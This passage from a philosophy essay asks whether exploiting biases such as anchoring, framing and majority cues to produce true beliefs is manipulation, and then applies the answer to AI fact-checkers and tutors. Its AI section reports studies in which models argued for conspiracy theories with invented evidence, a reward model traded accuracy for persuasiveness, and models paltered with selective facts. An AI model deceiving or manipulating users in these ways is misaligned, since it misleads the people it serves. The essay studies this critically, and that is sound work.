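They propose to rely on Mia's evidence instead. On one view of basing, her belief is based on the evidence if she believes the evidence supports it, whatever caused the belief. On another, the evidence has to be a sufficiently strong cause of the belief, but need not be the only or the last one. Nearly all human beliefs have some irrelevant causes, so we would know very little if having one ruled out knowledge. Alicia's photographs might have removed Mia's last resistance to a conclusion the evidence had already made attractive.

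Grundmann accepts that some nudges could work like this, but denies that Alicia's does. The photographs made Mia dislike John, and her dislike made her think him guilty. The photographs would have had the same effect if she had never heard the evidence. So the evidence didn't cause her belief, and he thinks a belief can't be based on evidence that played no part in causing it. This would be true even if Mia also believed that the evidence was good, because someone can recognise two good reasons for a conclusion and believe it for only one of them.

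His answers to the other objections are weaker. He offers no solution to the generality problem, though he notes that other philosophers have proposed some. He answers the objection that knowledge needs evidence by arguing that people know their own thoughts and feelings without inferring them from anything. He explains Norman's case by saying that the clairvoyant belief looks to Norman like a hunch, which gives him a reason to distrust it. But Mia would have a similar reason if she noticed that ugly photographs led her to believe John is guilty. Her knowledge would then depend on her not examining how she came by it, which is an odd condition for knowledge.

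Grundmann has two replies to the case in which only Mia changes her mind. The first is that other people's mistakes can matter. If you happen to look at a stopped clock only when it shows the right time, the false beliefs of people who look at other times help to explain why you don't know the time. The second is that he could define the method separately for each person, since people have different biases. This would let Mia keep her knowledge, but it requires another choice about how narrowly to describe a method, which makes the generality problem more pressing.

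### Knowledge from evidence the listener already has

Piedrahita and Vermaire doubt that Mia knows John is guilty, and they offer a harsher example. A juror believes a defendant is guilty because the prosecutors have skilfully exploited her racism. Her prejudice also makes her think the courtroom evidence supports the verdict. The defendant is in fact guilty, the evidence against him is strong, and these prosecutors use racist appeals only against guilty people. Grundmann's account seems to imply that the juror knows the defendant is guilty, as long as the method is safe. She also meets the condition of believing that her evidence supports the verdict. Piedrahita and Vermaire think she clearly doesn't know he is guilty.

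Piedrahita and Vermaire agree with Matheson and Joly Chock that a belief can be knowledge despite some irrational influence. Suppose you tend to blame thieves whenever you lose something, and then watch security footage of someone picking your pocket. You know what happened, because the footage would have convinced you without your bias. The juror's case is different if the evidence alone would not have convinced her. Piedrahita and Vermaire deny that someone can gain knowledge when the evidence leaves her undecided and a bias makes her believe.

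On their own account, nudges can lead to knowledge by enabling reasoning. Zuzu's nudge, for example, removes a distraction, which lets you draw a conclusion from evidence you already had. You are lucky that she stepped in, much as someone doing mathematics is lucky to have narrowly avoided a lack of oxygen. This kind of luck makes good reasoning possible but doesn't replace it.

This explanation doesn't assume that knowledge is merely safe belief, and it doesn't include Zuzu in your method of reaching the conclusion. It is also compatible with the view that a belief must rest on evidence. Similarly, if the court's reports had carried heroic portraits of John that kept his supporters from taking in the evidence, Alicia could have removed the portraits. A party member who then considered the evidence and concluded that John was guilty would know it, whether or not any other member changed their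 mind.

In cases A and C, the cue could work this way only if it led the listener back to evidence they already had, and it would no longer be working as a bias cue by the time they formed the belief. On this view, a nudge gives someone new knowledge by helping them respond to their evidence, and the charge of manipulation is weakest when it does so. Grundmann's view allows the same nudge to manipulate someone and give them knowledge, but only if a belief can be knowledge when the believer's own evidence did nothing to produce it.

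## What may still be wrong when the belief is true

A patient in case B can end up with a true belief, perhaps knowledge, and still object to how the health service led her to it. The service has a good defence. It had to word the risk somehow, either wording would have swayed some patients, and it chose the one that leads them to the truth.

### When some influence is unavoidable

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of Jones in the crowded subway car shows that an influence can be manipulative even if some influence was unavoidable. The health service can still defend its own choice as harmless.

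Other critics distinguish the wording from the act of choosing it. Patients have to read the figure in some wording, but the service could choose it by tossing a coin rather than for its effect. Miyazono replies that this doesn't change how rational patients are, because they are just as open to framing when the wording is random.

Tossing a coin to choose the wording would also leave fewer patients with a true belief than always using the positive wording. In the example used earlier to test Miyazono's conditions, 600 of every 1,000 patients form a true belief after the positive wording and 450 after the negative one, so tossing a coin for each patient would give about 525 a true belief, or 75 fewer. Those 75 would be wrong about the treatment and no more rational than before, and would gain only that nobody had steered them.

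The tutor in case A can't use this defence, because he didn't have to mention a number. Even if the student's own first guess was already holding her estimate down, he could have asked what might make the quantity larger than she thought, which would have countered that effect without adding a new distortion. Case C falls in between, because the reader will probably hear his neighbours' opinions anyway, but the fact-checker didn't have to bring them up.

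### Control over one's own thinking

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object to nudges on grounds of autonomy, which they understand as people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation. Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes their 2010 article at length. Hausman and Welch accept that a nudge leaves people's options almost unchanged. But they argue that when a nudge works by something other than rational persuasion, people's actions partly reflect the nudger's tactics and not just their own assessment.

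Hausman and Welch imagine a government that gets people to brush their teeth by flashing a subliminal message during television programmes. A driver who wears a seat belt to avoid a fine still chooses to wear it, though from a limited set of options, whereas a viewer who brushes his teeth because of the message hasn't chosen to. Hausman and Welch therefore think that shaping people's choices can be more intrusive than openly restricting them. In a passage that Gingerich (2015) quotes, they say that attempts to undermine someone's control over her deliberation are *prima facie* as threatening to liberty, broadly understood, as overt coercion.

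Bias cues are much weaker than this imaginary message, and Hausman and Welch make allowances for ordinary cases. They say that shaping must be permissible when it is unavoidable. They also care whether a nudge makes someone's thinking more distorted than it would otherwise have been. Both points favour the health service over the tutor. But they insist that deliberate shaping still imposes one person's will on another, even when chance would have influenced the choice just as strongly.

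One reply is that ordinary persuasion does this too, since a warm smile or an air of authority can make an argument more convincing. Hausman and Welch admit this, but think that offering someone facts and valid arguments differs greatly in aim from taking advantage of her inattention. Their answer shifts the objection from the effect on the listener to the speaker's aim, so it has the same difficulty as Klenk's account, which is that a speaker with the right aim could have exactly the same effect.

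Ahlstrom-Vij, who defends epistemic paternalism, gives a different reply. He argues that interference doesn't threaten autonomy in matters that people value only as a means to something else. Jurors, for example, want to reach the right verdict, so a rule that keeps misleading information from them serves their own purpose.

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, answers that the test is whether the person herself values working things out. Many people do, although jurors may care more about justice. By this standard, the tutor's anchor is harder to excuse than the health service's wording, because a student presumably wants to learn how to reach the answer, while a patient may only want to know whether a treatment is safe.

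### Who gets the chance to reason

Riley (2017), in *The Beneficent Nudge Program and Epistemic Injustice*, accepts that well-meant nudges are sometimes permissible, sometimes called for and compatible with respect for autonomy, but he objects to a whole programme of them. He builds on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people as knowers, typically because of prejudice against their group. He is concerned with a form called "reflective incapacitational injustice", which Breakey explains as a wrongful failure to help people in marginalised groups develop or use their capacity for critical reasoning.

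Suppose the health service finds that university graduates respond well to tables of figures, while other patients respond better to a reassuring sentence. It sends each group the kind of message it responds to. Both groups reach the correct belief, but only the graduates receive material they can examine and learn from. If the service does this for every treatment over many years, it may widen the gap that led it to treat the groups differently.

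The service could reply that sending everyone the tables would leave more of the second group with false beliefs and worse health, which would also be unfair. This is a serious reply if the only alternative is an unexplained table, but a weaker one if the service could teach people to read the tables. Riley's argument means that defending each nudge separately is not enough to defend the programme, though it doesn't settle whether a particular nudge is wrong.

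### Leaving the bias in place

An epistemic vice is a trait, attitude or way of thinking that obstructs knowledge, such as closed-mindedness. Meehan (2024), in *Epistemic Vices in a Non-Ideal World*, argues that nudges often hide such vices without curing them. In her example, your flatmate Harry gets all his news from unreliable sources. You offer him a discount on a trustworthy newspaper, warn him about his usual websites and leave neutral news programmes on the television. Harry may form better beliefs and still be as closed-minded as before.

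Meehan also discusses a Michigan policy that requires parents to attend an education session before they can exempt a child from vaccination. She reports that exemptions fell by 39% across the state and by 60% in the Detroit area. We can't tell from these figures how many parents changed their minds and how many just didn't want to attend the session, so the drop may not be the success against dogmatism that it appears to be.

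Fratantonio's *Can Epistemic Paternalistic Practice Make Us Better Epistemic Agents?* quotes an earlier version of the argument, in which Meehan compares a nudge to bubble wrap around a vase. The wrap prevents breakage, but the vase is still fragile once unwrapped. She adds that nudges can make matters worse, because people who don't exercise their reasoning lose it, as they lose unused muscle.

Fratantonio thinks these two claims fit together badly. If nudges are too superficial to improve someone's dispositions, it is unclear why they could damage them. If they can damage dispositions, we can't rule out that they might also improve them. This objection isn't decisive, since lack of practice can erode a skill but can't build one. But Fratantonio is right that how nudges affect reasoning over time is an empirical question, and Meehan's analogies don't settle it.

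Exploiting a bias to correct someone's beliefs also creates a conflict of interest. Hausman points out in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that nudges are meant to correct flaws in deliberation by using the mechanisms that produce those flaws. A tutor who uses anchors to correct his student's guesses could no longer do so if he cured her of anchoring, so the more he relies on anchors, the less reason he has to cure her.

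### Beliefs that the next cue can undo

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates compares true opinions to statues that run away unless tied down. The reader in case C has a belief of this kind. The fact-checker's remark raised his confidence from 0.30 to 0.70, multiplying his odds by about 5.44, although the evidence warranted multiplying them only by 1.5. If he now hears that most people in the next town reject the claim, which is equally weak evidence against it, and overreacts to the same degree, his confidence will fall back to 0.30.

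new odds = (7 / 3) / 5.44 ≈ 0.43

new probability = 0.43 / (1 + 0.43) ≈ 0.30

One remark has returned his belief to its starting level. If someone had taught him in the meantime to give majorities their proper weight, his odds would have fallen only to (7 / 3) / 1.5 ≈ 1.56, and his belief to about 0.61.

A neighbour who reached 0.70 by studying the evidence, but who overreacts to majorities as the reader does, would also fall to 0.30. The neighbour could then recover by going back to the evidence, whereas the reader has only his town's opinion to go back to.

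Breakey finds a similar weakness in beliefs produced by hiding evidence. In his main example, Anna wants to persuade Bob of her view on abortion. She gives him arguments she considers sound but leaves out true facts about fetal development because she thinks they would mislead him. Even if Anna is right, Bob doesn't know how to answer those facts when he comes across them. He has also lost the chance to make a mistake and learn from it. If he discovers what she did, he may stop trusting her on other subjects.

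A defender can answer that a fragile true belief is better than a firm false one. Sometimes the belief doesn't have to last. A patient who needs to decide about a treatment this afternoon may not be worse off if her belief fades next month. This answer is less convincing for the student, who will need to make other estimates.

### When others use the same cues

The cues in cases A, B and C work as well for a false conclusion as for a true one. Hausman and Welch worry that shaping choices is "so open to abuse", and this worry remains even if the present speaker is honest.

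Suppose the reader meets the same kind of social cue three times, once from the fact-checker about a true claim and twice from other people about false ones. If he raises his confidence in the claim from 0.30 to 0.70 each time, his average squared error is (0.09 + 0.49 + 0.49) / 3 ≈ 0.36. If he ignored all three cues, it would be (0.49 + 0.09 + 0.09) / 3 ≈ 0.22. The fact-checker's cue made him more accurate about her claim, but he would be better off without the habit she relied on.

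This counts against her only if her remark strengthens the habit, for instance by teaching him that trustworthy people settle questions by going with what most people believe. That is plausible, but none of the experiments described so far tested it. She can also reply that other people will go on using social cues whatever she does.

An honest speaker can also be wrong. In the three cases, the speaker knows the truth by stipulation, but real speakers can only believe that they do. Breakey points out that people who want to correct others' beliefs have biases too, including a tendency to overrate their own judgment. If they offered reasons, the listener might notice a mistake, but a cue gives the listener much less to criticise.

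When the speaker is a government, there is also a worry about power. Schmidt's *Power to Nudge* describes the objection that nudges are harder to notice than taxes or bans, so citizens find it harder to control the officials who use them. Citizens might accept every belief a health service has encouraged so far and still object to its being able to encourage more without oversight.

### Which objections show manipulation

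An objection to exploiting someone's cognitive bias to give them a true belief may show that doing so is manipulation, or only that it is wrong. To tell which, we can ask whether the same objection would apply to simply telling them the truth.

If the tutor had said, "The answer is 100," the student would still be prone to anchoring, would not have learned the method and might change her answer if someone contradicted her. These are fair criticisms of his teaching, but nobody would call it manipulation. Similarly, Riley's objection would apply to the health service if it sent graduates the figures and gave everyone else plain advice. So these objections bear only on the evaluation question.

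The autonomy objection concerns the student's control over her own thinking. When her tutor says "The answer is 100", she knows he is making a claim and can decide whether to trust him. When he names 175, she can't decide how far to trust the number, because she doesn't know it is influencing her. This difference helps answer the identification question if manipulation means interfering with that control.

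| Consideration | Identification question | Evaluation question |
|---|---|---|
| Some influence was unavoidable | Doesn't show that the cue isn't manipulation | Helps to excuse case B, but not case A |
| Loss of control over one's thinking | Supports calling the cue manipulation | Counts against the cue |
| Epistemic injustice | No bearing | Counts against programmes more than single cues |
| The bias remains | No bearing | Counts most against case A |
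| The belief is fragile | No bearing | Counts against cues whose effect needs to last |
| The cue works for falsehoods too | Matters if the listener's own thinking has to track reasons | Counts against cues that strengthen bad habits |

### Giving both wordings, and nudges to reason

Many of these objections are much weaker if the speaker had no better option. In case B, giving both figures would be a simple and better option. The service would still have to put one of them first, but the order probably matters less than the choice of a single wording. The main drawback is that the message would be longer.

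In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, Levy (2017) proposes another alternative, "nudges to reason", which make people more receptive to evidence. He cites the political scientist Adam Berinsky's research on rumours about President Obama's health reform, which found that corrections from Republicans worked on both liberals and conservatives, apparently because people expected Republicans to dislike what they were saying.

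Levy denies that these corrections bypass reasoning, as he does for other nudges. He argues that paying attention to who is speaking reliably helps people deliberate better. Someone who admits something unwelcome has probably seen strong evidence for it. The fact-checker could apply this in case C by quoting a local sceptic who changed his mind after examining the evidence, and by explaining what convinced him.

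The defence doesn't cover everything that happens to make people more accurate. Levy excludes mechanisms that evolved to raise many false alarms because missing a real danger was so harmful. A nudge that used one might lead someone to the truth on a particular occasion, but tracking the truth isn't the mechanism's function. The tutor's anchor isn't a nudge to reason either, since it makes the student responsive to an irrelevant number or a misleading hint.

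Levy originally worried, in part, that plain corrections can backfire and strengthen the false belief. Later work makes this worry less pressing. In 2019, the political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter reported testing corrections on 52 topics with more than 10,000 people and found none that backfired.

Keeling objects that an influence can engage someone's reasoning and still fail to respect their autonomy. Suppose you have to choose between A and B, and there are only two relevant pieces of evidence. Either one alone would give you overriding reason to choose A, but together they give decisive reason to choose B. If I tell you only one, you will reason correctly and choose A. I have used your reasoning, without bypassing it, to get the result I wanted.

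Keeling also imagines a law that makes a partisan newspaper print arguments from the other side. He thinks such a law would fail to respect the paper's readers, because it would treat them as unable to judge for themselves which sources deserve their attention.

In his reply, *Nudges to reason*, Levy (2017) agrees that people can use these nudges to deceive, but points out that they can also use arguments to deceive. The newspaper's policy would be deceptive if it were secret, but readers who knew about it would be free to skip the articles. Levy is right that none of this is a special problem for nudges, but Keeling's first example shows that engaging someone's reasoning is not enough. The fact-checker who quotes a former sceptic must also not hide important evidence on the other side.

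### Boosting and debiasing

A boost is an intervention that builds a skill people can use for themselves. Debiasing training is similar, but aims to reduce a particular bias. Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, describes teaching experts and laypeople to express risks as absolute numbers and to use simple decision trees. He doesn't oppose all nudging, but he objects to justifying it by people's supposed irrationality, because this makes education look hopeless, and he considers education a more sustainable solution.

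Boosts avoid several objections to bias cues. They leave the conclusion to the learner, and what she learns can protect her against later misleading frames. But they take time and need her cooperation. A doctor can reword a sentence in seconds, but teaching a patient statistics before an operation takes longer, and the patient may not want the lesson.

Few studies have directly compared how long boosts and nudges last. Henrico van Roekel, Joanne Reinhard and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested both as ways to get nurses to follow hand-hygiene rules, on three hospital wards over four weeks. The nudge reframed the message and the boost taught risk literacy. Both improved compliance. The nudge had the stronger immediate effect, but the boost's effect held steady for a week after it was withdrawn. The researchers call this finding tentative, and it concerns behaviour, not belief. Nudges can sometimes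 last too. Fratantonio cites a study of defaults in which any lasting effect depended on the kind of behaviour.

The evidence on debiasing is closer to case A. In 2015, the psychologist Carey Morewedge and his colleagues reported that a single session with a training game or a video reduced several biases, including anchoring, and that much of the improvement remained at least two months later. They didn't compare the training with a nudge, but their results weaken the excuse that a tutor has to use his student's anchoring bias because he can't reduce it.

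## What the verdicts imply for AI fact-checkers

The fact-checker in case C might defend her remark about the reader's neighbours by saying that evidence doesn't work on people like him. Experiments with AI systems make this harder to believe. In 2024, the psychologist Thomas Costello and his colleagues reported that a conversation with an AI model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories they had brought up themselves. The effects were unusually large (*d* = 0.79 and 1.15) and lasted at least two months. But besides offering evidence, the model was friendly, fluent and apparently neutral, and any of these qualities might have swayed people.

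### Which parts of an AI correction change minds

To separate these ingredients, Costello, Pennycook and Rand ran two experiments with 2,193 American adults (*Just the Facts*, 2026). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of OpenAI's GPT models and then rated their confidence again. In the first experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

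| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The model tries to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The model's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| The researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the model will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The model uses no facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts differed clearly from the standard one. In that version, the model still said the theory was false but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to empathy, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. The experiment could not detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so friendliness or apparent neutrality may still help a little.

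In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, 11.8 after a single message written for the participant, and 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic. Most of the effect therefore doesn't require a conversation.

Facts also worked best in a much larger study of political opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them using one of eight strategies. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to people's moral values worked less well than either.

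However, the most persuasive models were often less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They also trained a "reward model" to predict which of several replies would change a person's opinion most, and had chatbots send that reply. Among open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause, because telling a model to invent information produced more false claims without making it more persuasive.

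A long list of facts might also persuade people by triggering a bias. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is ordinary rational persuasion if people weigh the claims, but if they are only impressed by how many there are, the model is exploiting a bias even though everything it tells them is relevant. *Just the Facts* offers some evidence against this worry, since the model with shorter replies made about a third fewer claims and was no less persuasive.

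### One correction in four versions

Suppose someone asks an AI fact-checker whether antibiotics help people get over a cold. They don't, and the system could say so in four ways (the trial figures are invented):

1. Evidence only: "Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics work only on bacteria. In a trial, 40 of 100 people who took antibiotics were still ill after a week. So were 40 of 100 people who took a placebo."
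2. Evidence with expert consensus: the same text, followed by "Medical bodies that have reviewed the trials advise against taking antibiotics for a cold."
3. Evidence with majority opinion: the same text as in version 1, followed by "Most people in your country think antibiotics don't help with colds."
4. A frame: "Of 100 people who took antibiotics for a cold, 40 were still ill a week later."

Version 1 is acceptable on almost every account, though Klenk might object if the system would have sent a catchy tune instead had that worked better.

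Version 4 is worse than the health service's wording in case B because the service's figure was itself evidence about side effects. Here, the system could equally have said that 60 of the 100 had recovered, and neither wording shows whether antibiotics help, because the user doesn't know how many people recovered without them. If "still ill" makes him doubt antibiotics, his doubt comes almost entirely from the wording. The system could also easily have included the placebo group.

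The table shows how the main accounts classify the other versions, assuming that the system or its developer chose each addition because it would persuade.

| Account | Version 2: expert consensus | Version 3: majority opinion | Version 4: frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noggle, if the ideal is truth | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Noggle, if the ideal is belief in proportion to evidence | Manipulation only if meant to produce an overreaction | Manipulation if meant to produce an overreaction, which is more likely here | Manipulation |
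| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | Not manipulation if users can see why it is there | Borderline | Manipulation |
| Sunstein | Not manipulation | Not manipulation, unless it mostly bypasses reflection | Manipulation, at least mildly |
| Klenk | Not manipulation if the system included it because it bears on the claim | Not manipulation on the same condition, which is harder to meet | Manipulation |

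### Why expert agreement and popular opinion differ

Versions 2 and 3 both report what other people think, but the reports differ in strength as evidence. Suppose the user is 70% confident that antibiotics help, and that medical bodies reject 95% of false claims of this kind and 5% of true ones, while the public rejects 60% of false claims and 40% of true ones. Taken alone, the experts' rejection of the claim divides his odds by 19, and the public's rejection divides them by 1.5.

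after the experts' view: (7 / 3) / 19 ≈ 0.12, a belief of about 0.11

after the public's view: (7 / 3) / 1.5 ≈ 1.56, a belief of about 0.61

A user who drops to 0.11 after hearing from the experts is responding to a reason, while one who drops that far after hearing about the public is mostly conforming.

The two reports also add different amounts of evidence to the trial. A user can't tell whether the system picked the one trial that suited its conclusion, so learning that experts have reviewed all the trials gives him new evidence. But most people's opinions about antibiotics presumably come from doctors, directly or indirectly, so the majority's view adds little once the user knows what doctors think.

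The public can also be wrong about this claim. In a 2015 World Health Organization survey of 12 countries, 64% of respondents thought antibiotics could treat colds and flu. A system that used version 3 would have to cite opinion polls only in countries where most people were right. Its users would then see only majorities that agreed with the facts, and might learn to trust majorities more than they should.

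There is little direct evidence on how well versions 2 and 3 would work. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell more in conversations where the model cited more sources and experts, but this was only a correlation. The human-written consensus messages described earlier mainly changed what readers thought experts believed. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), about 100 people heard false health information from a chatbot and then a correction from the same chatbot, an "expert" chatbot or a web page. Belief fell by similar amounts in all three groups. This suggests that an expert label adds little by itself, but the sample was small and nobody read a report of consensus. None of these experiments compared evidence with a majority-opinion cue.

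### When the fact-checker is wrong

The fact-checker in case C knew that the claim was true, but AI systems often lack that knowledge. In July 2026, six popular chatbots debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia about three quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They failed less often than search engines.

Chatbots do worse on harder tests. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard asks some neutral questions, but other prompts assume that the false claim is true or try to get around a model's safeguards, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), so the 28% figure is not the error rate for an ordinary question.

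Both tests also start from false claims, so they don't measure how often a chatbot wrongly "corrects" a true one. Columbia Journalism Review describes one such case, in which an AI bot wrote mistaken notes on X about a video of a "No Kings" protest and later acknowledged the error. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which people believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labelled them as false.

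Better evidence makes AI fact-checkers much more accurate. Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models sorted more than 6,000 political claims into six categories from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The best setup scored 0.90 out of 1 with summaries of articles by human fact-checkers, and 0.27 without them. But the summaries covered claims that people had already checked. The British charity Full Fact asked chatbots about new claims just before it published its own findings, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Google objected that the trial used outdated versions of its models.

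Models can still make errors when they have good evidence. When the newest leading models summarised a document they were given, between 6.5% and 19.2% of their summaries contained unsupported material, according to figures in *GauntletScore* (2026). An overall accuracy score can also make a system look better than it is. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, found that six models were less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on supplementary ones.

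An imperfect system can still make people more accurate on average, but the more persuasive it is, the more accurate it has to be. Suppose people give a claim a 0.70 probability of being true, the system tells them it is false, and a bias cue lowers their estimate to 0.30. If the system is right three times in four, their average squared error falls from 0.39 to 0.19. A stronger cue that lowered their estimate to 0.05 would leave an average error of 0.23, and would make people less accurate than before if the system were right less than 62.5% of the time.

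Evidence has an advantage here because people can sometimes see that it is bad. If half the users in this example noticed when the system's reasons were mistaken and stayed at 0.70, while everyone else moved to 0.30, the average error would be 0.14.

It may be too optimistic to assume that AI persuades people better when it argues for the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 points when it argued for it, often using invented evidence. People apparently couldn't check the facts during the conversation.

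In a later experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate information. It still reduced belief about as well, but raised it by only 4.6 points, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory despite its instructions. The remaining rise suggests that a model can palter, as Mary did about Valentino, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. An AI fact-checker therefore has to check the impression its facts create as well as each fact.

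Errors also matter more when everyone asks the same system. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted about 1.67 million fact-checking requests to the AI models Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. An error rate of only 5% would mean more than 80,000 wrong answers. In a sample of 100 posts, the two bots agreed with human fact-checkers 55% and 58% of the time. The human fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64% of the time, so some of the bots' disagreements with them were over hard cases.

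Human fact-checkers make mistakes too, but they don't all make the same ones, so they can correct one another. In the simulations in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026), the more people relied on a single AI signal, the better the crowd preserved its correct verdicts, but the harder it was for the crowd to correct the wrong ones. Giving different users different AI signals was the most reliable remedy.

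Version 3 has a further problem. If an AI fact-checker persuades most people in a country and then cites their opinion to everyone else, it is citing its own verdict. A user who took the majority for independent evidence would count that verdict twice. The independent part of public judgment may already be shrinking. On X, users can attach corrections called Community Notes to other people's posts. Indicator reports research showing that fewer people took part after Grok arrived. AI systems wrote about 18% of the notes rated helpful in early January 2026.

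Errors also make it harder for a cue to give people knowledge in Grundmann's sense. At current error rates, a user who accepts a true claim because of a cue could too easily have accepted a false one.

### Contested claims and distrustful users

Sometimes nobody knows the truth yet. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one run within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the other within days of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The 472 participants in the first and 1,042 in the second held conspiratorial views about the event. Talking to an AI model about the event reduced their belief by about 7 points more than a chat about something else, and by about 6 points more than reading a list of known facts.

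In the Trump case, where almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on factual rebuttal than in conversations about older conspiracy theories, and more often stressed how much was still uncertain. This approach suits the goal of matching confidence to evidence better than the goal of producing true beliefs. Someone who is 80% sure of a plot without good evidence is too confident even if there was a plot, so a fact-checker can correct that confidence without claiming to know what happened.

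The same approach works when experts disagree about a health claim, such as whether a supplement prevents colds. The system can report the disagreement and what each side relies on. Citing public opinion would be especially misleading here, because it would seem to settle a question that experts can't settle with much more evidence.

Some users may distrust the source. If a user thinks medical bodies would advise against antibiotics whether or not they worked, because governments want to save money, then the likelihood ratio of their advice is 1 for him, and version 2 gives him no more reason to change his mind than version 1. If the added sentence still changes his mind, it does so through something other than the evidence. The trial may help more, provided he can look it up himself.

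Distrust of AI seems to be a smaller obstacle than one might expect. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand combined three experiments, they found that people with relatively low trust in AI still reduced their belief by about 10.7 points more than a control group did. The conversations also worked on people whose friends and family largely shared the theory, with an effect of 7.3 points. So evidence can change a belief that has social support, and a fact-checker doesn't necessarily need to counter one social cue with another.

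In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and his colleagues found that responses to Grok's fact-checks split along party lines when people knew the checks came from Grok. A company might therefore want to hide its AI's name, but that would make the influence more covert. Hiding that the source is an AI probably wouldn't help much. In a 2025 experiment, Esther Boissin and her colleagues found that conversations with an AI worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

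### What each verdict would require, and what it would cost

If a true result is enough to make a cue acceptable, an AI fact-checker may use any of the four versions, but only for claims it has verified. Wrong corrections harm the people who receive them, so the developer should keep a record of who received each verdict and tell them if it was wrong. Such follow-ups can work, since in the experiments where a model promoted conspiracy theories, a second conversation correcting its false claims brought belief below its starting level.

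If manipulation means moving people further than the evidence warrants, the system may cite majority opinion as long as it makes clear how weak that evidence is, for example by adding that the public is often wrong about medicine. The developer would also need to test whether users end up near the Bayesian benchmark, which is difficult because nobody knows the likelihood ratios for most claims.

On the hidden-influence account, the system must tell users why it mentions what other people think. The experiments suggest that this openness does little to weaken the effect, since telling participants that the model would try to change their minds made no clear difference. But the researchers disclosed only the model's aim, and disclosing a particular technique might put people off more.

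Klenk's account applies to training as well as to the text of a correction. The reward model Hackenburg and his colleagues built chose replies by how much they were likely to change people's opinions, which is close to what Klenk means by indifference to reasons. A developer who accepted Klenk's account would instead reward replies for giving users relevant and accurate reasons, and might have to give up a gain like the reward model's 2.3 points.

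A developer could instead accept that version 3 is manipulation and use it only when evidence has failed to persuade and the stakes are high, such as when a parent is about to give a child leftover antibiotics. This would limit the harm to people's control over their own thinking. But the system would have to judge when the stakes were high enough, and outsiders would find it hard to check those judgments.

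An AI fact-checker that uses evidence alone may persuade fewer people, but nobody has measured how much a majority cue would add. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, 16.5% of believers ended the standard conversation thinking their theory was probably false. Suppose a majority cue would raise this to 18.5%, which is 20,000 more changed minds among a million believers. If the system is right three times in four, about 15,000 of those people would have given up a false belief and 5,000 a true one.

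Avoiding cues that exploit biases might make an AI fact-checker lose more persuasiveness on health claims, because in the study by Akbulut and colleagues, telling the model to use manipulative cues made it better at reversing opinions about supplements. But that instruction covered eight cues at once, so the result doesn't show how much more persuasive real trial data would be with a truthful report of majority opinion.

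Using evidence alone probably sacrifices the most persuasive effect where there is little room for evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with champion debaters who had practised against them. The models changed opinions by 4.1 points more than the debaters did, but this advantage vanished when the researchers made the models write at human speed and limited them to about 50 words per message. Halving the length of the model's replies in *Just the Facts* did not make them less effective, but those conversations still contained nearly 600 words from the model on average. A note under a social media post may have room for only one or two sentences. A link to a longer explanation would help the people who open it, but a developer who used evidence alone would have to accept a weaker effect on everyone else.

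## What the verdicts imply for AI tutors

A tutor usually has a whole lesson and a student who has asked to learn, while a fact-checker replying to a social media post has a sentence or two to convince a stranger. The student's request makes it easier to excuse steering her beliefs, because correcting someone who wants correction is less clearly epistemic paternalism. But it also raises the standard, because she wants to be able to answer similar questions on her own, and a true belief about one question may not help her do that.

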